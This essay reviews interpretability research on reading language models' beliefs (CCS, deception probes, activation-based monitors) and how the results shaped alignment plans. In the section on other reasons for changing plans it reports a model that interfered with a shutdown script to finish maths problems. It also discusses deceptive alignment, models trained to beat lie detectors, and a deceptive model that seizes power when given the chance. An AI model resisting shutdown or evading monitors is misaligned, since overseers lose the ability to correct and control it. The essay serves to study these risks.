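For years, Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the previous year the team had moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable.

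Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such translations. As recently as May, the company thought the method required too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey considers reading models' internals urgent because the other checks may be getting worse. As models become more capable, they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in text, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also needs internal readings to investigate incidents, because the cause often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

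The earlier example assumed that the two checks' misses were unrelated. On that assumption, if the reader came to miss 60% of lies instead of 30%, the share of lies getting past both checks would double from 6% to 12%. Internal readings would then matter more, though they would be no more reliable than before. They may also become harder to confirm, since a model's written reasoning is one of the things researchers can compare them with.

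### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal of full understanding in December 2025. He compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose many wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that future AI will probably differ a good deal from today's models, and that people have a chance of predicting when a safety method will stop working only if they know why it works. His approach includes training networks in which most weights are zero, so that there are fewer connections to trace.

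The record gives him some support. The default deception probe worked on one kind of lie but was worse than chance on another, and its training scores did not show that it would fail there. The edit to Sonnet 4.5 worked, but the researchers understood little of what was happening in the model, so they had little basis for predicting whether the same edit would work on its successor.

Google DeepMind's team replied to a related criticism, that proxy tasks are narrow measures that miss the point of interpretability, by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding itself, as the search for a hidden goal does. Someone who thinks a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests can predict that removing it will make the model comply, and then check. The team accepts that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do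 very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on strategic deception. The team saw some progress on networks designed to be understandable from the start, but no sign that they would become efficient enough for frontier models.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata questions whether full understanding is as hard as both sides assume. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same ones. If that were right, researchers would have to separate those concepts before they could study the network.

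Cammarata, who helped find one of the original examples, now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. When he retrained the image network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to gradual growth. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

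He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the threshold for counting a response and the definition of a single job. A description that fits a neuron's strongest responses could also be spurious, like the brain activity a scan appeared to show in a dead salmon, unless it predicts what happens when someone changes the neuron. Labelling the parts of a network is also easier than explaining what they do together. An overseer might find one neuron for "the diamond is there" and another for "a viewer would think so", but still have to work out which one determines the model's answer.

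Even so, if the estimate holds up, researchers could study a model's own neurons instead of the approximations that SAEs provide, and ambitious work would look much more promising than it did to Google DeepMind in 2025. It would still be hard to prove a negative, the problem Nanda raised. In a network with a million neurons, the 2–4% that nobody understands would come to 20,000–40,000 neurons, which could easily include a mechanism that no one has found.

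## How far the results themselves moved researchers' plans

Alignment plans changed a lot after 2022, but they were already changing quickly before then. A researcher who reviewed the field in November 2023 wrote that its active research agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he joined it. A plan that appeared after the CCS paper or the Othello experiments may therefore have developed independently of them.

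The best evidence of influence is a researcher's own account of what they had expected, which result they saw and how their view changed. Few researchers left such accounts, and most of those are forum posts and comments. People seldom write to say that a result did not change their view, so these accounts probably exaggerate how much views changed across the field.

### First reactions to CCS

Burns and colleagues posted their paper on 7 December 2022. Burns soon explained how it fit into a larger plan in a companion post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. By April 2024, 29 posts and comments on LessWrong and a sister forum had linked to the companion post, 19 of them before May 2023, though most posts collect their links early. The 29 include news digests, duplicates and criticism, so the count measures attention rather than agreement.

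CCS still drew unusual attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, called it "Very Dignified Work!" According to a later review, OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about it. A forum moderator later recalled that people had often called it one of the biggest advances in practical alignment work, and knew of dozens who had wanted to start research in this direction.

Some readers said straight away that their views had shifted. One wrote that the paper had lowered their estimate of the chance of disaster "a bit", although they still had major concerns about strong models that might resist such a method. Another said that Burns's argument about GPT-n was moving them towards optimism, but that argument was about future models, which the experiments hadn't tested.

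Burns's own confidence also came before the results. He recalled thinking about the problem for a while and forming "a pretty strong intuition" that something like this should be possible. His experiments then showed no sign of success for some time. The first version that worked looked for the direction along which contrast pairs vary most. It took him several more rounds to arrive at a loss that explicitly requires opposite answers to be consistent. The paper derives the method from the logic of truth, which explains CCS clearly but doesn't follow the order in which Burns found it.

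### A reviewer who had expected failure

In January 2024, a LessWrong member who had done little probing wrote a long review of the paper and Burns's post, spending about eight hours on it. The reviewer had expected CCS to fail and was pleasantly surprised. They said this was a significant reason they became more convinced, around late 2022, that researchers should try the simplest method first. They argued that even an obvious idea that seems doomed is worth testing, because it may work after all or fail in an informative way.

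The reviewer had changed their mind about how to do research. On eliciting latent knowledge, they still guessed that language models have no real "truth" vector and that linear probes were unlikely to solve the worst case. They thought probes might work in the average case, and that only experiments could show how well. By then they no longer considered CCS in its original form especially promising.

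It is consistent to be surprised by CCS and still doubt that it reads beliefs. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | claim is true) / P(result | claim is false)

Suppose a reader gave a 20% chance to the claim that a search without labels can find anything like truth, and thought the CCS scores were eight times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. The scores would raise the reader's probability to about 67% (from odds of 1:4 to 2:1). A second claim is that the direction found represents the model's own belief and not its prediction of what people would say. On questions that people can answer, a belief direction and a prediction direction give nearly the same scores, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the reader's probability for this claim hardly changes.

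Later work also made the original result less surprising. Roger found that random probes reach 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, so many readers had compared CCS with too low a baseline. In a reply to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Burns pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors to a fifth.

### A team that tried to use CCS

Farquhar, Varma and their co-authors left the clearest record of experiments changing a plan. They had been excited about CCS and wanted to use it to detect deception by comparing a model's knowledge with its stated answers. In December 2023, after spending a lot of time on this, they estimated a more than 95% chance that CCS would not directly help any alignment strategy, and a 70% chance that the same was true of the wider family of consistency methods that use no labels. These estimates came from a poll of five of the six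 authors.

They cited their theorems and their experiments with distracting features. They also reported that on Chinchilla, an ordinary clustering method did about as well as CCS and varied much less from run to run. CCS had raised their hopes for ELK, but after their own tests they had "basically returned" to their earlier view that a full solution is somewhere between very difficult and approximately impossible, and that partial ones are hard but possible.

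The team's confidence rested partly on a conceptual argument that a very capable model would simulate many other agents and probably represent those agents' knowledge much as it represents its own. They had also tried to get CCS to pick up someone else's beliefs, using statements that people with a particular political stance tend to get wrong, but the resulting classifiers were inconsistent and inaccurate. The team became less confident that CCS would pick up such beliefs, though most members still put the probability at 90–95%, and one at 75%.

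### One finding, two opposite updates

Scott Emmons argued in a forum post that most of CCS's accuracy comes from contrast pairs and little of it from the consistency condition. Two commenters drew opposite conclusions from this.

In November 2023, in a discussion of a report on scheming AI, the first wrote that work in the style of Burns and of representation engineering seemed "surprisingly close" to revealing a model's beliefs and detecting deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. This made them substantially more optimistic. They counted Emmons's finding as progress because it suggested that anyone could find a concept's direction by comparing activations with and without the concept. Their example was a maze-solving network. Researchers subtracted its activations without cheese in the maze from those with cheese, then used the resulting "cheese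 vector" to control where the network went. They also cited representation engineering's gain on TruthfulQA, from 36% to 54%.

None of these experiments involved a deceptively aligned model. The commenter listed two problems for future work: telling a direct translator from a human simulator, and checking whether a lie detector still works after someone trains a model to beat it. Those are among the hardest parts of the problem, so "surprisingly close" was a stronger claim than the cited results could support.

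In January 2025, the second commenter named Emmons's post as the main reason they had become less excited about CCS. They had mostly hoped that writing the properties of truth into a loss function would give a robust measure of what a model thinks is true. If the loss contributed little, there was little reason for that hope. They thought discussion of simple concept representations had perhaps peaked in 2023, and that a "lazy version" of the idea had since fallen out of favour without being definitively refuted.

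These accounts barely mention the experiments on board games and maps. The January 2024 reviewer mentioned the Othello and chess networks only as results that fit with CCS. Nanda did update his views because of the Othello work, but about linear representations rather than world models.

### Why the paper became famous

One reply to the January 2024 review argued that many people had "dramatically overrated" the empirical results. The commenter thought readers had misunderstood what the experiments did and why the method worked, and had expected it to work in many cases where it doesn't. They thought Burns's conceptual ideas were good and somewhat original, but had spread much further because of this false impression.

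Another commenter suggested three reasons for the paper's fame. It came out shortly after the ELK report, when ELK was a new and exciting problem. Interpretability was arguably the leading research direction in alignment, and both Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had committed heavily to it. CCS also expressed "truth" mathematically, which appealed to a community that already cared about clear reasoning and wanted the idea to work.

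These reasons are guesses, but if organisations had already bet on interpretability when CCS appeared, as the second suggests, the paper can't explain those bets. A third commenter agreed that people had overrated the results, but said they were no more overrated than other work that "went viral" in the same community. The first commenter replied that the misconceptions about CCS had done more lasting damage, probably because the ideas themselves held up.

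### Doubts in 2023

Some of the criticism came early. In March 2023, three months after the paper came out, Roger warned that people had often "got a bit carried away" with a rough takeaway from its experiments, although he thought the direction was promising.

In August 2023, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* went much further, arguing that detecting deception with interpretability was out of reach, though its author admitted to overstating the post's claims to start a debate. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had listed eight levels of progress in interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception, and the post put the field at level 2. It also repeated Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model needn't be thinking about deception when researchers inspect it. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle, a model that has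 never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, yet still take the chance when it comes.

The post predicted that if Google DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, the discovery would be far more likely to have come from ordinary prompting than from interpretability alone. It recommended adversarial attacks, consistency checks and small models built to misbehave. Much of its argument was aimed at reverse-engineering, which is more demanding than using a probe. Later evidence partly supports the post, since behavioural lie detectors did better than truth probes in Anthropic's comparison. But editing Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations showed that its perfect test scores were misleading.

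### What surveys and funders add

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on which directions they found promising. Respondents were most excited about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and least excited about theoretical work. They generally didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment. The survey shows that interpretability was popular in 2024, but it had no earlier round for comparison and no question about what had changed respondents' minds. Berg and colleagues suspected that researchers preferred these areas because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. Their company pursues neglected approaches, so it has some interest in that explanation.

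Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a request for proposals in technical AI safety, covered 21 research areas, and the funder planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months. The funder's favourite topics included practical uses of model internals, such as probing and steering. It explained that real-world applications had been limited and that researchers had found few cases where methods that use internals beat methods that don't, so it was paying to find out whether such methods could be useful.

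In its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deception. It called interpretability "uniquely promising" for this purpose and began its case by observing that language models now commonly mislead users, even on simple tasks. That behavior would have been a reason to look for lie detectors regardless of what experimenters had found inside Othello networks.

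### Other reasons for changing plans

Nanda's case shows how hard these causes are to separate. In his July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said his view of mechanistic interpretability had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Simple probes had worked surprisingly well, a result close to the findings of 2022 and 2023. But sparse autoencoders had disappointed him, and models had started writing out their reasoning in English, which he called "so convenient" but "very fragile".

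Readable reasoning let Nanda's team complete one investigation without any interpretability tools, which Nanda found "slightly embarrassing" for his field. While working on maths problems, a model had interfered with a script that would shut it down, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. Nanda's colleague began with the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning. The model appeared to be confused, because it had been told to finish the problems and a shutdown would prevent that. When the team told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero, and they ended the investigation.

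The dates rule out some other explanations. ARC had turned to anomaly detection in November 2022, a month before the CCS paper. Google DeepMind changed direction only in 2025 and Anthropic only in 2026, and both teams cited the difficulty of fully explaining networks. Linear probes predate all of this. The January 2024 reviewer recalled researchers attaching linear classifiers to parts of networks since before late 2015, so someone would probably have built deception probes without CCS.

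### Odds, methods and popularity

The findings changed researchers' methods and ELK's popularity more than they changed how likely researchers thought it was to succeed. They gave ARC no reason to think the worst case was easier. Some people became more hopeful about the average case, but Farquhar's team went back to its earlier estimate. The lasting change is that researchers now test elicitation on real models, compare their probes with random ones, and check whether a method picks up some other prominent feature instead of truth. The 2026 study by Canavan and colleagues on Anthropic's alignment blog included that last check in its design.

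The effect on honesty training is harder to find. The people who recorded updates to their views mostly wrote about detecting beliefs and lies. One of them cited a gain on TruthfulQA, but it came from steering, which doesn't change the model's weights. Experimenters did gain new methods to try, such as using a lie detector to help decide a model's rewards. But developers could have developed confessions and honesty fine-tuning without knowing that models represent truth as a direction in their activations.

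Plans to oversee models by examining their internals changed most. Probes that need little compute became a standard method, and Nanda said in an interview that he had come to think a moderate benefit was likely but had given up on high reliability. The early findings made such probes look worth trying, but the case for using them rests more on later tests of deception probes and on the misbehaviour of newer models. This approach may also have become more popular than its chances of success justified. Nanda argued in the same interview that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular relative to other alignment research.
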